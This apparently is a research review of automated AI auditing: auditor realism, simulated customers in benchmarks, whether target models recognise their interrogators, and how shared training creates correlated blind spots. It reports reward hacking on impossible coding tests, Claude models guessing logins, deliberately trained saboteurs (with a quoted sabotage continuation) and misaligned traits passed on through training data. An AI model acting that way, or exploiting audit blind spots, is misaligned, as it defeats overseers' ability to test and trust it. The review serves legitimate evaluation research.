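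Lim and Neo's continuation audits begin with part of a real coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a whole setting. The auditor then takes over as the user for up to three exchanges. They continued each of 100 public sessions with three scenarios and three targets, for 900 audits in total. In a sample of 90, the audits had a realism win rate of 42%, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions. Petri audits of the same scenarios, built from scratch, had a rate of 29%. A target voiced possible suspicion in 5 of the 900 audits and in 1 of the 100 original sessions.

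This is the closest any of these methods has come to real use, although the win rates are not directly comparable because they come from different judges and sets of real transcripts. The 90 sampled audits came from only ten sessions, and much of each transcript was real text. The judge therefore had less invented text to find mistakes in, and the auditor's own messages might have been easier to detect without the real ones around them.

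### What the auditor reads

Giving an auditor real material can change more than how believable the auditor is. Slater and colleagues gave some of their auditors an open-source codebase. Others could read the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper and transcripts of the target's attempts at that benchmark, which measures cheating on impossible coding tests. The table shows the average scores for reward hacking.

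| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 | Grok | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok | DeepSeek | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok | Grok | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

The researchers summarize these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies those odds. The codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.28, and the benchmark material by 24.7. If a transcript had a 50% chance of scoring above some point on the scale, the codebase would lower that chance to about 22% and the benchmark material would raise it to about 96%. The codebase had a clear effect only when Grok was the auditor, because scores under GPT-5.6 were already near the minimum.

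Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave auditors only the abstract, without the transcripts that could have shown them what this particular target tends to do. The abstract describes tests that no honest solution can pass, which are a good way to tempt a coding agent to cheat. The researchers' own seed instruction did not mention impossible tests. When they switched to Kissane and colleagues' seeds, which do call for one, the benchmark material no longer raised the scores, probably because the seeds already supplied the idea. An auditor that had learned about the benchmark in training might use the same trick without being given the material.

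The effect of the codebase is harder to explain. It may make the auditor less inventive, because the auditor builds the scenario around whatever the code contains and so tempts the target less strongly. The lower score would then reflect poor testing. Alternatively, the target may behave better in a realistic setting, perhaps because shortcuts seem more acceptable in a toy exercise than in a real project. In that case, the lower score would be the better guide to real use.

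The realism ratings partly fit the second explanation. With Grok as the auditor, the codebase raised the realism of the reward hacking scenarios from 6.8 to 8.3 for DeepSeek and from 6.3 to 7.5 for Grok, and cheating fell in both cases. But the codebase also changed scores where realism barely changed. When Grok audited itself for harmful compliance, its score fell by 2.6 points while realism rose by only 0.1. When GPT-5.6 tested for sycophancy, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0, again with little change in realism. A general tendency to behave better in realistic settings would not produce these opposite changes.

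The codebase therefore probably changed what the auditors asked, though it may have had other effects too. The evidence is only moderate, since the judges agreed poorly on realism and a target may notice cues they miss. Researchers could test the explanations directly by keeping the auditor's requests the same and changing only the surrounding code.

The reward hacking result also appears to conflict with that of Kissane and colleagues, who found no significant change when they gave auditors real materials. Slater and colleagues reran those scenarios with the original materials and their own models. On their 1-to-10 scale, cheating fell in three of the four pairings of auditor and target. When the same audits were scored with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, the differences were in the same direction but not significant. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because a yes-or-no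 question is a coarser measure.

### Simulated customers and real ones

A questioner's skill also affects tests that involve no misbehavior, such as the customer-service tasks in the widely used benchmark τ-bench. Jain and Sandhu found that their GPT-5.5 agent did better or worse depending on which model played the customer. They also checked whether each customer had followed its instructions. The table shows the agent's success rates on two of the several groups of tasks they used.

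| Customer model | Airline tasks | Retail tasks | Customer followed all its instructions (average across all task groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 89% | 86% |
| Gemma 31B | 84% | 76% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemma 26B | 88% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 92% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% | 59% | 60% |

The agent's success rate doesn't reliably show whether the customer followed its instructions. Playing the customer, Qwen and GPT-5.4-mini broke their instructions about equally often, but the agent had its best airline result with one and its worst with the other. Almost a quarter of the successful conversations contained a violation. In one, the customer said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did, and the benchmark still recorded a success. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria for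 identifying violations and applied them, so the violation figures depend on how that model interpreted the instructions.

A simulated customer that follows its instructions may still be easier to deal with than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout and found that it succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one example, a simulated customer arranged a return in three turns, while a person took eight, partly because the person gave details only when asked.

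Asking GPT-5-mini to act more like a person did not solve the problem. The researchers told it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration when something went wrong. It became less polite and gave away less at the start, but it also hedged too much. Its overall similarity to human customers fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's results with it moved further from those with people. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people or play roles than it did with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

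Simulated customers don't always make a test easier. Seshadri and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants on 18 tasks. The average with a simulated GPT-4o customer on the same tasks was about five points higher, at 50%, because the researchers had chosen tasks whose success rates with that customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The 67% to 76% they reported for simulated customers covers 115 tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 45.2%.

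That small average difference hides larger errors in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this is expected, because tasks selected for repeated failure will usually go a little better on another attempt. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

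The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. On average, its success rates with the simulated customer differed from its success rates with people by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

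## Whether the target recognizes and adapts to its interrogator

Two auditors could make the same request and get different answers because the target worked out which model was asking. For this to happen, the target must be able to tell one model's writing from another's, do so unprompted during a test, and behave differently as a result. Evidence for one step is not evidence for another. A model that can name the author of a text when asked may never think about authorship while reviewing code. A model that behaves differently with a certain partner may be reacting to the partner's words without having identified it.

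### Identifying a model from its writing

An auditor's messages probably contain enough clues to identify it, even when it is playing a customer or a developer. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier on word sequences and stylistic features. It identified the model behind a chatbot with 98% accuracy after a few turns of ordinary conversation. But it was trained on labeled conversations with each candidate model, and identifying them was its only task.

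*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can identify which model family wrote a response, as part of an ability it calls interlocutor awareness. Nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) each read a single answer to a task, such as a math problem, a news summary or a moral question, and chose the family that wrote it from a list. The instructions listed which features to examine and allowed the answer "cannot identify". The test used 100 items from each of six datasets.

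The models did best on their own families, with many above 90% accuracy. This looks like self-recognition, but a model that always named its own family would also score well on its own texts. Choi and colleagues therefore reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The GPT models scored 0.37 on their own family's math answers. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so a model that answered "GPT" every time would find every case and be right two times in nine, for an F1 of

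2 × (2/9 × 1) / (2/9 + 1) = 0.36.

The GPT models also scored close to zero on every other family, so their result is little evidence of recognition. The Claude models did better. In a check on the order of the answer options, they scored about 0.4 on both Claude and GPT texts, which a model could not do by always giving the same answer.

Models identified the right family 33.8% of the time when the model that wrote the text was released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was newer. Guessing among five families would give 20%, so they did no better than guessing on newer models. Choi and colleagues conclude that familiarity from training is a major factor, although the older and newer writing models may also have differed in how distinctive they were. If they are right, a new target is more likely to recognize an old auditor than an old target is to recognize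 a new one. Developers often use an older model to audit a newer one, as Anthropic did when Mythos 5 audited Mythos 5.1.

In a further experiment that was closer to an audit, the identifying model chatted with another model for up to three turns and then guessed its partner's identity. It was not allowed to ask who its partner was. Most models improved with more turns, but the GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. Each pair had only 20 conversations, and the identifying model was told that its partner was an AI and to look for clues.

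Later tests of newer models conflict. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to pick the author of a text from a list of the same ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For texts of around 500 words, they picked GPT or Claude models in 97.7% of their guesses, although those models had written 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing to those families. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written the text and used that phrase more than any other model.

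In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers pose the question. They tested up to 21 models and found that models were more accurate when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone. Models also tended to claim the better text as their own. They were almost always right when the other author was a much weaker model, and worse than chance when it was stronger. After the researchers accounted for this preference, most models still picked their own text from a pair somewhat more often than chance.

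Some models can recognize their own writing, but the ability is modest and easy to confuse with a preference for good writing. An audit is closer to the harder version of the test, because the target sees only one auditor's messages and has nothing to compare them with.

### Noticing without being asked

Research on prefilling shows how much difference prompting makes. Prefilling means inserting text into a conversation as if the target had written it, and prefill awareness is the target's ability to notice this. Some safety tests use prefilling to put a target in a situation it would rarely reach by itself. In Lim and Neo's continuation audits, the targets similarly took over coding sessions they had not written, but the researchers did not check whether any target disowned the earlier messages.

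Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on how they were made, and never denied writing text that it had written.

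In another experiment, the researchers replaced one turn in ordinary conversations. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 how likely it was that a turn had been replaced, it gave a replaced turn a higher probability than an original one about 80% of the time. But when they asked models to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. The others may have noticed the change without mentioning it. Still, the results show that asking a target about authorship can greatly overstate how likely it is to raise the subject during a test.

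The wording of the question also affects the results. With the strongest prompts, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, but warning models about prefilling before they answered also increased false alarms. The prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) went further and told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, then listed signs to look for. Results from such prompts measure what a model can work out when told to look.

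Even when a model correctly says whether it wrote a message, it may be relying on a clue unrelated to writing style. Inspect, the testing software that Wang and colleagues used, had added hidden formatting tags to some messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written those messages, and removing the tags changed how often models disowned the text. In tests with records of coding work, Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

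Prefill awareness also differs from recognizing an auditor. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may notice inserted text by comparing it with an internal trace of what it intended to write. A target never intended to write the auditor's messages, so it has no such trace for them and would have to rely on style and content alone.

### Noticing and acting on it

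The prefill experiments also show that a model's behavior doesn't always match what it recognizes. Wang and colleagues recorded whether Opus 4.5 detected an insertion and whether it returned to its original preference. In 32% to 40% of cases, it did only one of the two. When they inserted the opening of its answer, the model detected the insertion but went along with it 28% of the time. When they inserted a whole earlier turn, the model returned to its original preference without detecting the insertion 28% of the time.

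Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Contradicting a model's usual preference affected whether the model followed the reasoning much more than whether it detected it. A researcher could therefore mistake a model's disagreement with the inserted view for recognition that the text was not its own.

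### Telling a model who its partner is

Most experiments on adaptation tell the model who its partner is, so they show what a target might do if it knew, but not whether it would recognize its partner without being told.

Choi and colleagues had models answer 100 questions twice, once when told which model would judge the answer and once with the judge described as "Anonymous". The judge then chose between the two answers. For each pair of answering model and judge, the researchers divided the number of wins for the named-judge answer by its number of losses. Most ratios were above 1, which suggests that models can tailor answers to a known judge. DeepSeek did worse when told it would judge itself, with a ratio of 0.63, or about 39 wins in 100.

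With 100 questions, chance could easily produce any ratio from about 0.67 to 1.5 between equally good answers. Ties also counted against the answer written with the judge's name, so DeepSeek's 0.63 may not reflect a real disadvantage. Most ratios were above 1, which is more convincing than any single ratio. However, the experiment had no condition with the wrong name, so a model may write a better answer because it has been told that a specific, capable system will read it, whichever system that is. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and an ordinary audit does not tell the target who the judge is.

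The same researchers found that knowing a partner's identity helped most when models could put it to use. Models explaining math problems to a weaker model raised its accuracy by up to 10% when they knew its name. Models trying to get another model to break its safety rules did not do significantly better overall when they knew which model they were attacking.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and choose how many to put in a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and is split equally, so each player earns more by giving nothing, even though their combined total is highest when both give everything. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing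 itself.

They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, without reminding the models of their partner each round or asking for their reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round each model gave when it was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Instructions to both players | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favor the common good | −2.25 | −0.47 |
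| GPT-4o | Favor yourself | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Favor the common good | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Favor yourself | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Favor the common good | −1.10 | +0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Favor yourself | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | Favor the common good | −2.83 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 | Favor yourself | +2.64 | −0.63 |

With the original wording, the label changed contributions by up to about four points in some pairings. For every model except Llama, a gap of two or three points appeared in the first round, before either player could react to the other's choices. With the new wording, most differences shrank to less than a point, and three of the eight in the table changed direction. A partner's name can therefore matter a great deal, but its effect in the second experiment could not be predicted from the first.

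One possible reason is that the label revealed something about the experiment. In a few rounds, Sonnet 4 remarked on the repeated instructions, and in one game it complained about the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and who its opponent was. Orne would have called the reminders demand characteristics. When four real copies of Sonnet 4 played together with instructions to favor the common good, they contributed up to 2.5 points more if they knew they were copies. This is the opposite of the result with the false label, but the number of players also differed.

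Long and Teplica did not tell any model that it was playing a human, but Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) did in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models to name something, such as a city, and either match or avoid matching the answer of an unseen partner, described as another language model, an exact copy of the model or "another person". The models' written reasoning about the partner changed with the description, but the average rate of matching answers changed by at most two percentage points in every comparison, and no change was statistically significant. However, models that do not reason before answering were significantly better at avoiding a match when told that the partner was a copy. A target may therefore mention its interrogator's identity in its reasoning without behaving any differently.

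Labels had a much more consistent effect in groups. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families elect a leader or agree on whom to exclude. Each agent messaged two others every round, and none gained anything by favoring its own family. The researchers labeled the agents with their true families, shuffled the labels so that they were false, or gave no labels. They scored how closely the groups that formed matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

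| Labels | Experiments in which groups split by family | Match between groups and families |
|---|---|---|
| True | 12 of 12 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled | 12 of 12 | 0.18 to 0.69 (with the false labels) |
| None | 0 of 12 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

The agents formed groups around the labels even when the labels were false or were colors instead of family names, so they were not relying only on what they knew about a particular model. The runs without labels are the best evidence here on spontaneous recognition. If the agents had recognized and favored their own family's style, groups should have formed along family lines, but none did, even though the agents read each other's messages for many rounds. These were fairly small open-weight models in a voting game, though, and stronger models might notice more.

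### Reacting to words without knowing who wrote them

A partner can change a model's behavior even when the model isn't told who the partner is. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to both the post and the first reply, with no names attached. They measured how often the second reply hedged, or softened a claim. All the models in the main experiment shared the same Llama base model but differed in their later training.

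| Author of the first reply | Second reply by R1-Distill | Second reply by Tülu-DPO | Second reply by Meta's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 34% | 20% | 40% |
| Tülu-DPO | 16% | 21% | 34% |
| Meta's own version | 20% | 28% | 40% |

R1-Distill, a version trained to reason at length, hedged twice as often after a reply from a model of its own kind as after one from Tülu-DPO. It might have recognized a similar model, but reasoning-style text could also lead it to continue in the same style without any recognition. Tülu-DPO hedged about equally often after either reply, so such text does not make every model hedge more. The effect depended on the pairing, like the auditor-target interaction in an audit. Zhang and colleagues detected hedging with a word list whose agreement with a model judge was only fair, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

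### Separating the auditor's words from its name

Researchers can test whether a target reacts to an auditor's words or to its identity by varying the two separately. Auditors A and B each question the target. In half of each auditor's conversations, the researchers tell the target that it is talking to A, and in the other half that it is talking to B. This gives four combinations of auditor and label, and the label is false in two of them. The table shows invented sycophancy scores for some possible results.

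| A's words, label A | A's words, label B | B's words, label A | B's words, label B | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | The target reacts to the words, whoever it believes wrote them |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | The target reacts to the believed identity |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Both matter: B's words add two points and B's label adds one |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | The target reacts to a mismatch between words and label |
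| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither matters, or the target ignored the label and both auditors write equally effectively |

If s(A,B) is the average score for A's words under label B, the three effects are

words: [s(B,A) + s(B,B)]/2 − [s(A,A) + s(A,B)]/2

label: [s(A,B) + s(B,B)]/2 − [s(A,A) + s(B,A)]/2

mismatch: [s(A,B) + s(B,A)]/2 − [s(A,A) + s(B,B)]/2.

A mismatch effect would be the most interesting result, because a target can react to a false label only if it has some idea of how each auditor writes. The false label might then make it suspect a test and behave better. If scores varied as much as in Slater and colleagues' sycophancy audits, 20 conversations per combination would give a margin of error of about 0.9 points for each effect. That would be enough to detect the two-point differences in the table, but not to reliably detect the one-point label effect.

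Researchers must keep the auditor from seeing which label the target was given, since the label could change what the auditor writes. The label can also change the target's first reply, and the auditor responds to that reply, so the auditor's messages may differ between labels from the second turn on. Researchers can isolate the label's direct effect by sending the same prewritten messages under each label, then use live auditors to measure how the effect grows. They also need to check every place where a name could appear. In one version of its experiment, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) removed model names from what the models saw of each other's work, but a fact-checking model still passed its own name along.

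A target that sees a label naming a model also learns that it is talking to an AI. This would ruin the refund audit's scenario, in which the target is supposed to believe its user is a hurried developer. The test suits scenarios in which the auditor already poses as another AI system, as in some of Anthropic's audits. These scenarios also provide a good comparison condition, in which the target knows its partner is an AI but not which one.

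That condition can show whether the target had been inferring the auditor's identity. Suppose auditors A and B get scores of 3 and 5 when the target is told only that each is an AI, but 3 and 3.5 when both are labeled A. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.5 even though the auditors still write in their own styles, so much of the original gap would seem to come from an identity that the target had inferred and that the label replaced. If the gap stays at 2 points, either the target is reacting to the words themselves or it does not believe the label. Asking the target after the conversation who it thought it was talking to can help distinguish these explanations.

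## When tester and tested share training

Shared training between auditor and target can distort a test even if the target never works out who is asking. Two models that learned from the same material may have picked up the same mistakes. Even without favoritism, the auditor may not report a mistake that it would make itself, because it does not know to look for it.

### Degrees of relatedness

Two models are most closely related when they have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes them copies. Others share only a base model, the model a developer has after the first long stage of training on text and before teaching it to act as an assistant. Models can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

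| What the two models share | Example | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | Instructions, settings and chance |
| Base model | Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version | Later training, such as safety training |
| Developer | GPT-5.5 auditing GPT-4.1 | Base model, size and age |
| Teacher | Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on output from its R1 model | Base model and original developer |
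| Some training data | Most pairs of current models, since developers all use text from the public web | Almost everything else |

These relationships do not form a single scale from close to distant. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained is related to Meta's models through its base model and to DeepSeek's through its teacher. Which relationship matters more depends on where a fault came from. A false belief that is common on the web was probably already in the base model, while a habit of reasoning may have come from the teacher. Outside researchers often know only the developer's name, because companies rarely publish which base model or training data they used.

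### How a shared background can bias a test

An auditor can miss a failure because its scenarios leave out the situation that would reveal it. Suppose its seed instruction is to test whether a coding assistant deletes things carelessly. The auditor invents a server containing data it has learned to treat as valuable, such as a customer database and some backups. A bank may also have to keep old access logs by law, and someone who had worked at one might start the test with those. If neither model has learned to treat logs as valuable, the auditor won't include any, and the audit won't show whether the target would delete them. The transcript will still look like a thorough audit that the target passed.

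The auditor may also see a fault and not recognize it as one. A whole family of models can share a fault, as Anthropic reported in September 2026. When Claude models were using a computer and reached a login screen without a password, every production model tried to guess the login in 100% of attempts. Some training environments had rewarded this. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use environments and found that about half encouraged some kind of cheating or made it possible. Comparing one Claude model with another would not have shown that the guessing was unusual, because they all did it.

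People reviewing the training by hand noticed the problem. Anthropic had earlier used older Claude models to look for openings in new environments, but they missed some. Anthropic attributes this to the older models being less capable, which fits a later finding that weaker models could find more of the openings with more computing time and better prompts. A shared blind spot is another possible explanation.

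A related auditor may also invent scenarios that resemble the target's training. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude models to develop new ones. They generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and help assess the finished model. The same line of models can therefore write both the training data and the tests. A target trained on a thousand model-written stories about hurried developers will probably do well on another, even if it would do worse with a real developer who writes differently.

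Familiar scenarios can make the target look worse as well as better. If the target's training rewarded guessing passwords, an auditor that invents a login screen like those in training will bring out the habit more readily than one that invents something new.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose that a target's reply contains a fault, and that both the auditor and the judge have a chance to notice it. Each of them misses 20% of such faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they tend to miss the same faults, the figure is higher. For two models that each have a miss rate of m, and whose misses have a correlation of c,

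probability that both miss = m² + c × m(1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss the fault | Judge misses a fault that the auditor missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second model still reduces misses from 20% to 12%. But a researcher who assumed the two models were independent would expect only a third of the actual number of undetected faults.

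This calculation applies when either model can catch the fault alone. Often an audit needs both, because the auditor has to draw the fault out before the judge can recognize it. The audit then misses the fault if either model fails, which happens 36% of the time with independent misses and 28% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. Correlation lowers the total here because the two models miss the same faults more often. Faults that both miss are harder to recover, however, because replacing only one model will not reveal them.

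A comparison between targets depends most on whether the auditor misses more of one target's faults than another's. Suppose two targets have ten faults each, only one of them shares training with the auditor, and the auditor normally misses 20% of faults. It finds eight faults in the unrelated target. In the related target, five faults come from the shared training, and the auditor misses all five. It also misses one of the other five, so it finds only four. The related target therefore appears to have half as many faults as the other.

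### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two good models mostly agree because both are right, so their overall rate of agreement reveals little about shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

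CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement would be about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also picks up similarities that don't show in the final answers.

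Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Elliot Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after examining more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on four-option questions would match 33% of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

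Choosing an auditor from another company therefore probably gives some independence, but less than one might expect. Part of the similarity may also come from flaws in the exams. Some questions are badly written or have wrong answer keys, and the best models may all be marked wrong on these because they all answered correctly. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

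Neither study measured auditors. A multiple-choice exam shows which facts a model gets wrong, but an auditor has to decide what to try and what counts as bad behavior. Models that share many factual errors could still probe a target in different ways. No one has measured the correlation between an auditor's misses and a judge's, so the 0.5 in the calculation is only an example.

### What models pass on through training data

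Developers now train many models on text written by other models. In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues trained small student models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, then used the same three models to compare the students' answers. The judges tended to pick their own students' answers, a bias the researchers called preference leakage. The bias varied widely between pairs of judges. It was much weaker when the judge was a different model from the same family as the one that wrote the training text.

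The judges were poor at recognizing their own students' answers, so the bias probably arose because teacher and student had similar ideas of a good answer. A relationship that the models' names don't reveal can therefore bias a test. But the students all answered fixed questions, so the experiment tested only judging. An auditor might similarly accept a familiar style of answer and press less hard, but the study could not show this.

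In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Some kinds of misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student had different base models.

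Treutlein and colleagues mention a possible example from their work. They told a model to sabotage Anthropic, recorded its work, deleted the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained another copy on what remained. When they later prompted one of the trained models with "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." But some of the recorded work contained open sabotage, so the model could also have learned the goal directly from that.

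Subliminal learning could give an auditor and a target from one base model a common trait that nobody would find by reading the training data. The auditor might still notice the trait in the target. The research also gives no reason to think that an auditor passes on traits during a test, because the effect depends on training. When Cloud and colleagues only put the numbers in a model's prompt, the model did not pick up the trait. A target reads an auditor's messages in the same way, without any change to its weights.

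Research on model-written benchmarks comes closer to the auditor's job. Wenda Xu and colleagues (2025) had models write test passages for translation and also grade the translations. When translating into English from languages with little training data, a model had an advantage on the benchmark it had created. The test passages and the grading each contributed to this bias, and together they produced a larger one than either did alone. One cause was a lack of variety in the passages.

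Peiwen Yuan and colleagues (2025) found the same self-bias in other benchmarks and traced it to three sources. The model that wrote the questions chose subjects that suited it, used a style that suited it, and sometimes put its own mistakes into the answer key. When the target shares one of those mistakes, the test counts it as correct.

These results show that questions can favor the model that wrote them even when another model does the grading. But the question writers were not trying to find faults. A model that writes about what it knows will tend to make the test easy for itself, while an auditor looking for weaknesses might use the same knowledge to make the test harder.

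### A formula for the same-family effect

To measure whether related auditors produce different scores, a researcher needs at least two families, a and b, with a model from each family acting as auditor and as target. This produces four average scores. If the first letter is the auditor's family and the second is the target's, then

same-family effect = ½ (aa + bb − ab − ba).

The formula subtracts the average score of the mixed pairs from that of the related pairs. The table gives invented sycophancy scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

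| Auditor | Target from family a | Target from family b |
|---|---|---|
| Family a | 3 | 5 |
| Family b | 6 | 6 |

The same-family effect is ½ (3 + 6 − 5 − 6) = −1, so targets look one point less sycophantic on average with a related auditor. Each auditor and each target appears once in a related pair and once in a mixed pair. An auditor that is pushy with every target, or a target that is sycophantic with every auditor, therefore raises both sides of the subtraction equally.

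Leaving out any of the four combinations removes this protection. A researcher with only the auditor from family a would see scores of 3 and 5 and might conclude that it favors the target from its own family by two points. Half of that gap comes from target b being more sycophantic in general. A researcher with only the target from family a would see scores of 3 and 6 and might attribute the whole three-point gap to shared training, although two points come from auditor b being pushier.

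Slater and colleagues had Grok audit itself but never used GPT-5.6 as a target, so their scores cannot fill the table. Grok's result when it audited itself could reflect shared training, the way Grok questions every model, or something particular to GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek, the unrelated pair used for comparison. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* comparison came closer to the right design, with auditors and targets from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its main charts average the two auditors' scores.

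Lim and Neo acknowledge the same limitation in their continuation audits. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only auditor and the only judge, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the three targets. Audits of V4 Pro scored 3.0 percentage points lower on realism than the real sessions they continued, while the gap was less than half a point for the other two targets. Lim and Neo speculate that the shared model family could be the reason.

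The study's own check on transcript length makes this doubtful. With the audits and the real sessions cut to the same length, the average gap for V4 Pro disappeared, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest one, at nearly four points. On overeager behavior, V4 Pro averaged 1.50 out of 10, between GPT-5.6 Terra's 1.38 and Kimi K3's 1.53. The study used only one auditor, so nobody can tell whether V4 Pro would have scored differently with an unrelated one.

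A person also checked some of the judge's verdicts without knowing which target was which. For two of the three behaviors, the person agreed with the judge on all 18 cases that were clear enough to decide. For the third, they agreed on 7 of 10. Such a check can reveal that a judge is lenient toward related models, but not what a related auditor failed to ask, because the person reads only the conversations the auditor produced.

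Even a complete table does not prove that kinship caused the effect. Auditor a might write curt messages, and target a might resist curt users, for reasons unrelated to their common training. With only two families, the formula also cannot show which one produced the effect. The effect of −1 could mean that both auditors are one point easier on their relatives, or that one is two points easier and the other treats everyone alike. If one auditor is lenient toward its relatives and the other is equally harsh, the formula gives zero. Testing several families would show whether related pairs consistently differ from mixed ones.

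### Developers that audit their own models

A developer that audits its own models usually relies on auditors related to those models. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well Anthropic's audit would detect a Claude model that sabotages the company's work. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two harmless models derived from the same version. Anthropic's automated agent then audited all five, using about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts.

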